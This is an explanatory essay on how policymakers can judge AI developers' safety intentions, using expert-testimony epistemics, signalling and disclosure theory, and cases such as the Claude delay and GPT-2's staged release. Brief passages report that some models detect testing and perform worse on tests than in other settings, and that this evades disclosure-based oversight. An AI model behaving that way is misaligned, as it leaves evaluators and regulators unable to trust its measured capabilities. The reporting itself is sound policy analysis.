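# How policymakers can judge the intentions of AI developers

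## Why officials find AI developers hard to judge

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, known in AI policy as frontier developers, have made public promises about safety, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or holding it back if the tests go badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, notes that most such promises are voluntary.

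Officials have to decide how far to rely on these promises. A legislator who believes a company's assurances may see no need for a law, and a regulator with a small staff may spend its time elsewhere. Most officials cannot interpret the technical evidence themselves, and the company usually holds most of it.

Most of the information that reaches officials comes in documents the developer writes. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a developer's report on a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks differ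 in the risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one, so two companies with frameworks may have promised quite different things. There is also no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Intention and competence

The intention that matters to officials is what a developer will do about safety when it takes money or time, not how its executives feel. A chief executive may sincerely worry about dangerous AI and still run a company that will not delay a launch by a month. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

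A developer's competence is separate from its intentions. Suppose one developer tests a model honestly for six weeks, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and criminals then discover a use that its testers missed. Meanwhile, a rival skips most of its tests to get to market early, and its model turns out to be harmless. An official who judges them by outcomes alone will punish the first company and reward the second, even though only the first was sincere.

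Whether a company is incompetent or unwilling also affects what officials should do next. Better tests and technical help can fix incompetence, but they do little about a company that doesn't want to run the tests.

### Three gaps in what officials can see

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side knows things that matter to the other and are hidden from it. In AI, part of this asymmetry concerns plain facts. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Researchers have shown, for example, that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, but an official who has not seen a company's data has only its word that the data was filtered. Bengio and colleagues grant that there are legitimate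 reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, including training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Officials cannot tell from outside whether a company is keeping information secret for legitimate reasons or to hide bad practice.

Outsiders also cannot see how developers behave internally, including how hard the safety team looked for problems, how much time it had, and what employees are doing with unreleased models. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so an outsider who studies the public product is not studying the company's most capable system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could usefully report to governments, including near misses and cases in which a company's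 own review procedures did not work or staff did not adopt them. Only insiders would know about most of these. Sceptics also cannot rebuild a leading model to examine it, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Some things are unknown even to the developer. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, explain why it produced a given answer, or offer a robust, quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harm. Test results can also mislead them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some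 have performed worse on tests than in other settings.

This shared ignorance makes intention harder to read. A sincere developer can say in good faith that its model is safe and be wrong, while an insincere one can skimp on testing and, when something breaks, claim that nobody could have known. Forcing companies to publish more would not show officials which kind they are dealing with. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a related argument from a comparison of six AI oversight arrangements. It argues that disclosure would largely fix the problem when a tool is opaque because its maker claims a trade secret, as with the sentencing software used in some American courts. But even full access to a model's inner workings and training records does not fix it when the model can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Rost worked alone, rated the cases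 himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, so it should carry modest weight. The practical point seems right to me only in that it fits the gaps above. Disclosure helps with hidden facts and someone on the premises helps with hidden conduct, but only research helps with what nobody knows.

### Expertise in government

A government could narrow these gaps by employing people who understand the technology as well as the companies do, but few can at present. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the federal government "playing catch-up". The report contrasts this with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work and the state employed the experts. By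 the report's figures, private companies also own almost 94 percent of the compute in the United States (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), and the country houses 74.4 percent of the world's total.

Regulators in other industries can use legal powers to get the information they lack. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. AI officials have mostly relied on companies to volunteer information, and Egan and colleagues expect that to work less well as companies have more to lose by being open. Some governments have set up their own testing bodies, but a body that depends on a developer's goodwill for access is partly relying on the goodwill it is trying to measure.

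Companies, for their part, lack national security expertise, and an official with access to intelligence may understand a threat better than the engineers do. That understanding helps the official judge how much a safeguard matters, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the company will pay for it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers have long worked on a version of this problem. Plato had Socrates ask whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In the standard modern treatment, *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts over the other when he cannot become an expert before deciding. A legislator is in this position when a company scientist calls a safeguard adequate and an academic calls it useless.

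Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. The list is mainly meant to help the novice work out which expert knows more. An official judging a developer also needs to know whether it will keep its word, and the five kinds of evidence are not equally useful for that. All five are less reliable when most of the experts work for AI companies.

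Officials can judge experts partly by how they argue. Much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true, but he can still follow how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of superior knowledge, though Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can imitate it. AI adds a further problem, because a company's scientist can answer an academic's objection by citing an internal test she has never seen. The academic, who may be right, then loses the exchange because she lacks the data.

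Agreement seems safer, since a hundred experts should beat one. Goldman shows with some simple probability that this depends on their independence. Let H be the claim that a safeguard works, and let X and Y be two experts who both assert it. The strength of their joint testimony is a ratio: how likely they are both to assert H if it is true, divided by how likely they are both to assert it if it is false. The ratio splits into two parts:

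[P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

In a hypothetical example, X vouches for working safeguards 80 percent of the time and for broken ones 40 percent of the time, so X's endorsement doubles the odds that a safeguard works. If Y is just as reliable and reaches a view independently, Y's agreement doubles them again, to four times the starting odds. But if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals one and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

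Colleagues at one company share an employer and unpublished results, so an official who counts their opinions separately may be counting one opinion many times. Experts at rival companies are more independent on technical questions, but much less so on whether the industry needs a law. An official who lacks knowledge of the field will also struggle to tell which experts are independent of each other.

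Credentials indirectly have the same weakness, because they depend on the judgement of people already established in the field, who may mostly work in industry. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrated expertise. Even a perfect credential would only measure competence, so a doctorate in machine learning is no evidence that its holder's employer will postpone a product.

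Interests bear on intention more directly, and they are often easy to discover. Goldman's example comes from a 1999 article by Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it does not prove that anyone lied, since companies may simply have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs.

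Nearly every AI expert would fail a conflict-of-interest test, often because of ties to a developer, so the test can't help officials choose among them. Rejecting everyone who fails can also discard good advice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers should tell governments more, even though two of the ten people who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind and a third did his share of the work there. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves some extra credit, and the theory of costly signals explains precisely why. Outside critics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders when it competes for funding.

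Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know the subject. Officials can check promises in a similar way. If a company says in May that it will publish its test results by September, an official needs no technical training to see in September whether it did.

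This makes track records the most useful of the five for judging intention, with some large caveats. A company may keep a dozen easy promises and break the first hard one. When catastrophes are rare, a clean record on them is weak evidence of a company's intentions. The leading developers are good at building and predicting the technology, but officials can easily mistake that record of competence for a record of keeping promises. When a company supplies the facts about its own conduct, its track record is only as reliable as those facts.

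### What gets legislators' attention

Goldman's novice weighs evidence patiently, but real legislators receive a lot of email, and a field experiment gives some idea of what they respond to. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the message. Some told a story about AI, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control version only described the organisation. The messages also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. They measured who clicked through to more material, and who signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators.

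Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, so the six-point difference does not prove that stories work better. Their later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes some of the stories. One was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The ethical and economic framings were equally effective.

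Clicks measure attention, so the experiment doesn't show whether the legislators believed what they read or voted differently because of it. It does suggest that technical evidence attracts no more attention than a good story, even on a technical subject. Developers and their critics can supply both. The politics may also have changed since 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, examines whether the apparent bipartisanship of early American AI policymaking will last.

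Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails, whichever version they received. The legislatures least able to check a company's claims were also the hardest to reach with information about those claims.

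## Signalling theory and what makes a promise believable

An official who cannot check a developer's claim can still ask what an insincere developer would have had to give up to make it. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s to explain hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who can't observe applicants' ability before hiring could learn about it from a diploma. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that education does not make people better workers. A diploma can still identify able applicants if they find it easier to get than others do.

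In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the abler ones half as much. Being taken for an abler worker raises a worker's wage by 1, so a weaker worker won't get the education if the employer requires more than one unit, while an abler worker will if the employer requires less than two. Any requirement between one and two units therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though the education doesn't make them more productive.

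### A delay that tells two developers apart

The same reasoning can be applied to two hypothetical AI developers in place of the workers. Both say they put safety ahead of speed, but only one is committed to it. Officials can't tell which one, but they can see whether a developer postpones a launch by six months for testing. Being believed is worth 70 to either company, for example through lighter supervision and government contracts. The delay costs the committed developer 40 and the uncommitted one 100.

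The committed developer has a net gain of 30 if it delays. The uncommitted one would have a net loss of 30, so it launches on time. Officials can now tell them apart without understanding the test results. Economists call this a separating outcome.

Delaying a release distinguishes a committed developer from an uncommitted one only while being believed is worth more than 40, the cost of delay to the committed developer, and less than 100, the cost to the uncommitted one. Suppose a large defence contract raises the value of being believed to 120. If officials still give full credit to any developer that delays, the uncommitted one will accept a cost of 100 to gain 120. Both developers then delay, which economists call pooling, and officials learn nothing from it. The more generously governments reward trustworthy behaviour, the more reason they give untrustworthy developers to imitate it.

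Officials who notice the imitation will give less credit for a delay, and some of the imitators will then drop out. Suppose there are 100 developers, 50 of each kind, so an official starts by giving any one of them a 50 percent chance of being committed. All 50 committed developers delay, and so do 25 of the uncommitted ones. Of the 75 that delay, 50 are committed, so a delay should raise the official's estimate to 67 percent:

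P(committed | delay) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

In this example a launch without a delay is more informative than a delay, since only uncommitted developers do that.

The mixture, in which only some uncommitted developers delay, can also be stable. Suppose the reward for delaying is proportional to how far officials believe the developer, and complete belief is worth 150. Belief of 67 percent is then worth 100, which equals the cost of delay to an uncommitted developer. If more uncommitted developers delayed, belief would fall and the reward would no longer cover that cost.

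Spence also showed that a requirement can persist even when meeting it reveals nothing about the people who meet it. If employers assume that anyone without a diploma is a weak worker, and diplomas are easy enough to get, everybody gets one and no employer sees evidence against the assumption. Safety frameworks could become similarly uninformative once customers and officials expect every developer to have one.

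An act of the right size also has to be available. If developers can choose only between a one-week pause, which any of them could manage, and scrapping the model, which none could, a committed developer cannot show that it is committed. If a six-month pause is already enough to distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones, requiring twelve months only burdens the committed ones more.

### Why the delay would cost one of them less

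Everything above depends on the gap between 40 and 100. The reason for the gap isn't obvious, because both companies would lose the same sales if they went six months without a product.

Delaying a release for testing has a lower net cost for a committed developer than for an uncommitted one because the committed developer values the results more. Suppose a six-month delay costs each of them 100 in sales. The committed developer wants to find and fix dangerous faults and values the test results at 60, so its net cost is 40. The uncommitted developer doesn't care about those faults unless they embarrass it, so its net cost is nearly 100. The committed developer's net cost may be lower still if it scheduled the testing from the start, or if it employs people who would resign over a rushed launch.

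Some differences in how much developers lose by waiting have nothing to do with sincerity. A developer with plenty of cash and a year's lead might lose only 20, whatever it thinks about safety, while a committed but struggling rival loses 90. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can vary with one quality of the sender and not another. So a delay may show that a company is rich or ahead, or that its product isn't ready.

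For the same reason, advice against the adviser's own interest deserves extra trust. Someone who loses money if people believe a claim has little reason to make it unless he thinks it is true. But officials need to be sure that he would lose money.

### When a promise binds

A delay is something officials can watch happen. Most of what developers offer is a promise about the future, which costs nothing on the day they make it. For a company that weighs only gains and losses, such a promise binds when:

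chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a developer has promised to finish its safety tests before release but would gain 100 by skipping them to launch first. To deter this, the penalty must exceed 500 if the chance of being caught is 20 percent, but only 125 if the chance is 80 percent. Better detection can therefore substitute for a much larger fine, which is useful where legislators won't pass large fines (a contested issue in California's debate over two AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53). Fines are also limited because a company cannot lose more than it has.

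The gain from breaking a promise changes over time. A developer may sincerely promise not to skip tests in a quiet year, when the penalty for skipping them is larger than the gain. Three years later, with a rival about to launch, the gain is ten times as large and exceeds the penalty. The promise fails because its terms were set when there was less competitive pressure. An official could have foreseen this by asking whether the penalty would still be large enough when a rival was close to launching.

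Secrecy makes a promise harder to believe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that could agree to slow their research, and assumes that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag, when it deploys the result. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, because a firm that cheats is caught later and can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Officials who see only released products would also learn of the cheating only after this lag.

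In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests raising the chance that false safety claims are caught by setting up a global system of rewards for insiders who report them. Insiders might report a secret data centre, for example, or a developer that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. The precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's bounty scheme. If the global system worked, it would rarely pay out, because companies would expect to be caught and so wouldn't make false claims.

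Losing a reputation for honesty can also be a penalty for breaking a promise. Spence modelled job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to invest in such a reputation, but he noted that people who return often might do so. Frontier developers release new models and make new promises every few months, which should make their promises more believable as long as they care about being believed next year. A company may care less if it is convinced that whoever wins the current race wins everything.

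### What developers can convey by talk alone

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. A company's blog post calling its model safe is cheap talk if nobody can check the claim and the company faces no penalty for being wrong.

Talk can be informative even when nothing backs it up. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

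In a hypothetical case, a model's risk lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and an official wants restrictions that match the risk. The developer also wants tighter restrictions on riskier models, but always 10 points looser than the official does. If the official believed exact figures, a developer with a model at 60 would report 50. The official would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract more, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

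A less precise report can still be believable. Suppose developers say "low" for any risk under 70 and "high" for anything above it, and the official responds with restrictions of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model has a risk of 80 wants restrictions of 70. Since 85 is closer to that than 35 is, it truthfully says "high". At a risk of 60 it wants 50, so it says "low". The developer and the official want restrictions 10 points apart, and with that gap a believable report can distinguish at most two ranges. With a gap of 2 points it could distinguish up to five, and with a gap of 25 points no report would carry any information.

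A report of "low" risk covers 70 percent of all cases, so it reassures officials very little, while "high" narrows the risk to the top 30 points. Officials who know that a developer favours looser rules should therefore learn more from its admissions of danger than from its reassurances.

A developer may exaggerate a danger when its warning would slow down a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that receives a warning has to consider whether the sender is exaggerating to hold it back. In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their thresholds for acting on risk too high, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. Disclosing evidence selectively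 to make a danger look worse can also undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. To be as credible as possible, a warning must rest on evidence that the receiving lab can come close to verifying for itself.

An official faces much the same difficulty when the market leader warns of catastrophe and proposes a licensing scheme that small rivals would struggle to afford. The warning may well be true, but giving it isn't clearly against the leader's interest.

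Talk about intentions is less useful than talk about risk. Committed and uncommitted developers want about equally for the official to think they are committed, so the overlap of interests that makes cheap talk work is missing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies and reaches a similar conclusion: statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent by themselves, because they would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. Rosenstock suggests asking about a signal's "fakeability", meaning how easily a developer can send it without doing what it stands for.

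### Four ways of paying for a signal

Political scientists borrowed the idea of costly signals to explain how governments convince each other that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes between leaders tying their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, and sinking costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon left unexplained why leaders do bluff in some real cases.

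In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI and includes language-model releases as one of its case studies.

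| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time | No | Tools that account for how data centres use AI chips |
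| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or acts that make the sender lose something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but a company bears sunk and installment costs whether it backs down or not. The examples also vary a lot in strength, so policymakers need to ask Spence's question of each one, which is whether an insincere sender would have lost more by sending it.

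Tying hands is the least burdensome method for an honest developer. If it was going to run the tests anyway, promising to run them adds no burden. But the method is only as good as the penalty for breaking the promise. CSET includes unilateral policy statements under this heading, but if nobody enforces such a statement, a developer can make it without intending to keep it.

Sunk costs are weaker evidence of commitment than they seem. Suppose two developers each spend 50 on a testing facility. If neither can recover the money, whether or not it keeps its promise, and both place the same value on being believed, Spence's condition fails and they will act alike. The spending separates them only if the committed developer gains more from being believed, and an uncommitted one could easily gain more because it has more to fear from a suspicious regulator. Officials should therefore be slow to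 treat a large safety budget alone as proof of commitment. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, but a company reveals very little about its intentions by obeying a mandatory rule.

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it year after year is an installment cost. For an AI company, building an office for outside examiners would be a sunk cost, and paying the examiners every year would be an installment cost. Installments let officials check repeatedly whether the company is still paying. But the payments can stop, so Quek argues that installments of this kind may need tied hands to support them. A contract with a heavy cancellation fee would be one way to tie the company's hands.

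Reducible costs directly make a promise less expensive for a developer that keeps it than for one that doesn't. Suppose a developer spends 50 on tools for inspecting its models, and the tools save it 40 when it carries out the inspections it promised. Its net cost is 10 if it keeps its word and 50 if it never inspects. Quek compares this to packing your bags before threatening to move out. The spending is weaker evidence of commitment if interpretable models also sell better, because an uncommitted developer would then build such models for the money.

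Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over disputed territory and whose signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. High costs of all four kinds made the threat more believable than it was with no cost, but low costs did so only if they were reducible.

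The experiments measured what people find credible, which may differ from what actually is. The participants weren't officials, and the threats came from unnamed countries. Applied loosely to AI, the results suggest that a developer's small sacrifices won't convince anyone unless they visibly make its promise easier to keep.

### Silence as bad news

Officials can sometimes learn a great deal without any costly act. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which the sender can say anything from models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Economists trace the second approach to 1981 articles by Grossman and by Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*). The best-known result of that approach is that a sender's silence can reveal what it is withholding.

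Imagine five developers whose models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. Officials know the spread of scores but not who got which. If all five keep quiet, officials assume the average, 60, about each of them. The developers with 80 and 100 scored higher, so they publish their results. The silent ones now average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. That leaves an average of 30, and the developer with 40 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the developer with 20 silent, and officials can infer its score.

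This only works if officials know that a result exists. Suppose there are five more developers that never ran the test, and their models are on average just as safe as the others. The developers with scores of 60, 80 and 100 still publish. But the silent group now consists of five untested models averaging 60 and two tested ones at 20 and 40, for an overall average of about 51. Both weak performers do better by keeping quiet, as long as officials can't tell whether a silent developer skipped the test or scored badly. A developer that expects a poor score also has a reason not to test. A rule that every developer must run the same test would stop weak performers from passing as untested, even if publication stayed voluntary.

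Officials also have to assume the worst when a company stays silent, and polite officials may not do so. The published figures must be complete as well as true, because a company that runs twenty tests and publishes only the best four can mislead officials without lying about any of them.

Silence also stops being strong evidence against a developer if a committed one might plausibly keep quiet to protect its security or trade secrets. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could attest to a claim without sharing all the evidence behind it. His own standard would require outsiders to have high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that any turn towards intentional harm would show early enough for others to act. He judged that no testing before release had come close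 to this standard at the time.

### Rivals as informants

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the old idea that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant, assuming that the information is verifiable. A sophisticated decision-maker, such as an official who knows the subject and what the parties want, may not need the competition, because he can draw the right conclusions from one party's silence. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any given fact then helps some party, which will disclose it.

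Legislators are likely to learn most from competing parties when the rivals want different outcomes and both hold the evidence. AI policy only partly meets these conditions. A safety campaigner and a developer have opposed interests, but the campaigner can't produce internal test results she has never seen. Two rival developers know the technology equally well and would each be glad to expose the other, but they can't see each other's records. When a legislature is deciding whether to regulate the industry at all, both may also prefer that it doesn't. Giving outsiders access to developers' records would help legislators learn about more disputes, because some outsiders already have a motive to look for problems.

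### When honest developers won't send the signal

Signalling works best when sincere senders lose little by sending the signal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is often true of threats but much less often of reassurance. A country determined to fight loses nothing by saying so publicly, because it never intends to back down. A peaceful country that cuts its army to prove it is peaceful becomes weaker against everyone, including third parties.

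A developer that tells officials it can be trusted is offering reassurance, and the third parties are its competitors. In the numerical example, suppose that in a close race the committed developer would lose 80 by delaying instead of 40, while being believed is still worth 70. Neither developer would then delay, and an official who concluded that both were insincere would be wrong about the committed one.

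Some evidence suggests that people in the industry see their position this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. It also quotes Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, calling for coordination to slow the race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason why holding back alone is unattractive even to a lab that cares about the risk. In its illustrative model, three racing labs get through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. One lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The figures depend on the model's calibration and aren't a forecast, but the reasoning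 matters for signalling. If holding back alone makes the world only a little safer, a committed developer has less reason to accept the loss.

Officials may learn more from how a developer responds to a rule that would also bind its rivals than from whether it waits alone. A sincere developer that would fall too far behind by waiting alone should welcome such a rule, so opposition is harder to excuse. Support is weaker evidence, since a leading company might like a rule that it can afford to comply with and its competitors can't.

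Yoder argues that a rising power with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing them would provoke stronger countries to hold it back. In his example, American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China's cooperation would outlast its rise. AI companies are in a similar position if they expect to become much more important than they are now. Their good behaviour while a government can still regulate them heavily is limited evidence of how they will behave when it can't.

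No higher court can enforce promises between countries, but a government can write a company's promise into law and attach a penalty for breaking it. It should therefore be easier to tie a company's hands than a state's, at least while the government is still the stronger party.

### Indices and personal impressions

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis doubted that deliberate signals deserve much weight. He separated signals, which a sender can issue whether or not they are true, from indices, which observers believe are tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions and are hard to fake. Quek quotes Jervis as puzzled that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little for the American military position. Jervis thought receivers ought to discount such gestures, yet international politics is full of them. Quek answers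 that gestures like fallout shelters also carried reducible costs, since they would have made a war less costly for the United States to fight.

Spence adopted the two terms but defined them slightly differently, using "index" only for things a person cannot alter. A past record counts as an index because nobody can change it. For an AI developer, useful indices might include how much computing power its safety team has received, how far ahead of past launches it began testing, and whether it has ever postponed a launch because of a test result. This record is informative because the company mostly created it for other reasons, with no official watching.

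Companies have a reason to manipulate indices once officials start to rely on them. If a regulator counts safety staff, a company can raise the count by giving some of its engineers safety titles. Rosenstock calls this gamification and lists it among the problems a signalling framework has to address. An index that is very expensive to falsify will stay reliable for longer than a job title, and officials will be harder to fool if they use several indices instead of announcing a favourite.

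Signalling theory assumes that decision-makers weigh costs and evidence in the way its models require. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that neither political leaders nor intelligence agencies followed the textbook account of costly signals very closely. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities.

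Legislators meet AI executives in private and at hearings, and a thoughtful, worried chief executive makes a strong impression. Some are no doubt worried, but an insincere executive can easily sound worried too. A later experiment that Quek cites, by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in 2018, more encouragingly found that elite participants responded to costly signals much as the general public did. But they were responding to written scenarios and had never met the people making the promises.

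## Models held back from release

Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, which OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. CSET's 2023 report, which applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI, judged Anthropic's delay more convincing than OpenAI's system card. The report argued that the rush that followed ChatGPT obscured what the system card might have conveyed about OpenAI's commitment to safety.

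Spence's test mostly supports ranking a held-back model above a system card as evidence of a developer's intentions. A system card takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but an uncommitted developer can accept both and still launch on schedule. By holding back its model, Anthropic gave up months of revenue and the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. However, hardly anyone foresaw how much that chance was worth, and giving something up reveals less about a company's intentions if the company didn't expect it to be valuable.

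### What kind of cost the Claude delay was

CSET classed the delay as an installment cost, which fits its own definitions poorly. It defines installment costs as those incurred in the future and sunk costs as those incurred at the start.

By October 2023, when CSET published its report, Claude was on sale and Anthropic could no longer recover the revenue it had lost during the months of delay, so that loss looks like a sunk cost. Each month of delay did add to the loss, but Anthropic could have stopped this at any time by launching. The best defence of CSET's label is that a late entrant may go on losing customers for years. That part of the cost does fit the definition, although it would be very hard to measure.

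The label matters because a sunk cost gives officials no leverage over what the company does next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rival states about its AI, and finds that sunk costs are weak evidence in that setting too.

They add that a state's aims can change along with its leaders or its power. Anthropic delayed Claude and released it after a rival had launched, so officials could infer at most that the company didn't want to go first in 2022. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised the largest version as better than its peers on most common benchmarks.

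### Altman's objection to the comparison

Helen Toner, who wrote the CSET report with two colleagues, also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Futurism, citing an email seen by the New York Times, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her for criticising the company in the paper and said it put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Signalling theory supports this point, since she was criticising her own company.

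Accounts of what followed differ. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board when they were already seriously discussing firing him, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports a New Yorker account in which directors compared notes and found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative.

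The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Pressure from staff and Microsoft led to his return four and a half days later, and Toner lost her seat. The paper seems to have set off the last quarrel but not to have been the main cause of the dismissal, since Toner says Altman had been withholding information from the board for years. Officials who rely on CSET's comparison should still know that Toner, who helped write it, sat on the board of the company that fared worse in it and was soon in open conflict with that company's chief executive.

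### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI set the precedent for holding back a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The software agency NineTwoThree notes on its blog that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later co-founded Anthropic.

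Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the staged release of GPT-2 is weak evidence against this. OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019, so waiting cost it almost nothing in sales and brought it a lot of attention, and a laboratory with no commitment to safety could have done the same. The lack of visible harm afterwards doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, because a sincere developer can overestimate a danger, and nobody could have been sure in February what people would do with the model.

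### Claude Mythos Preview

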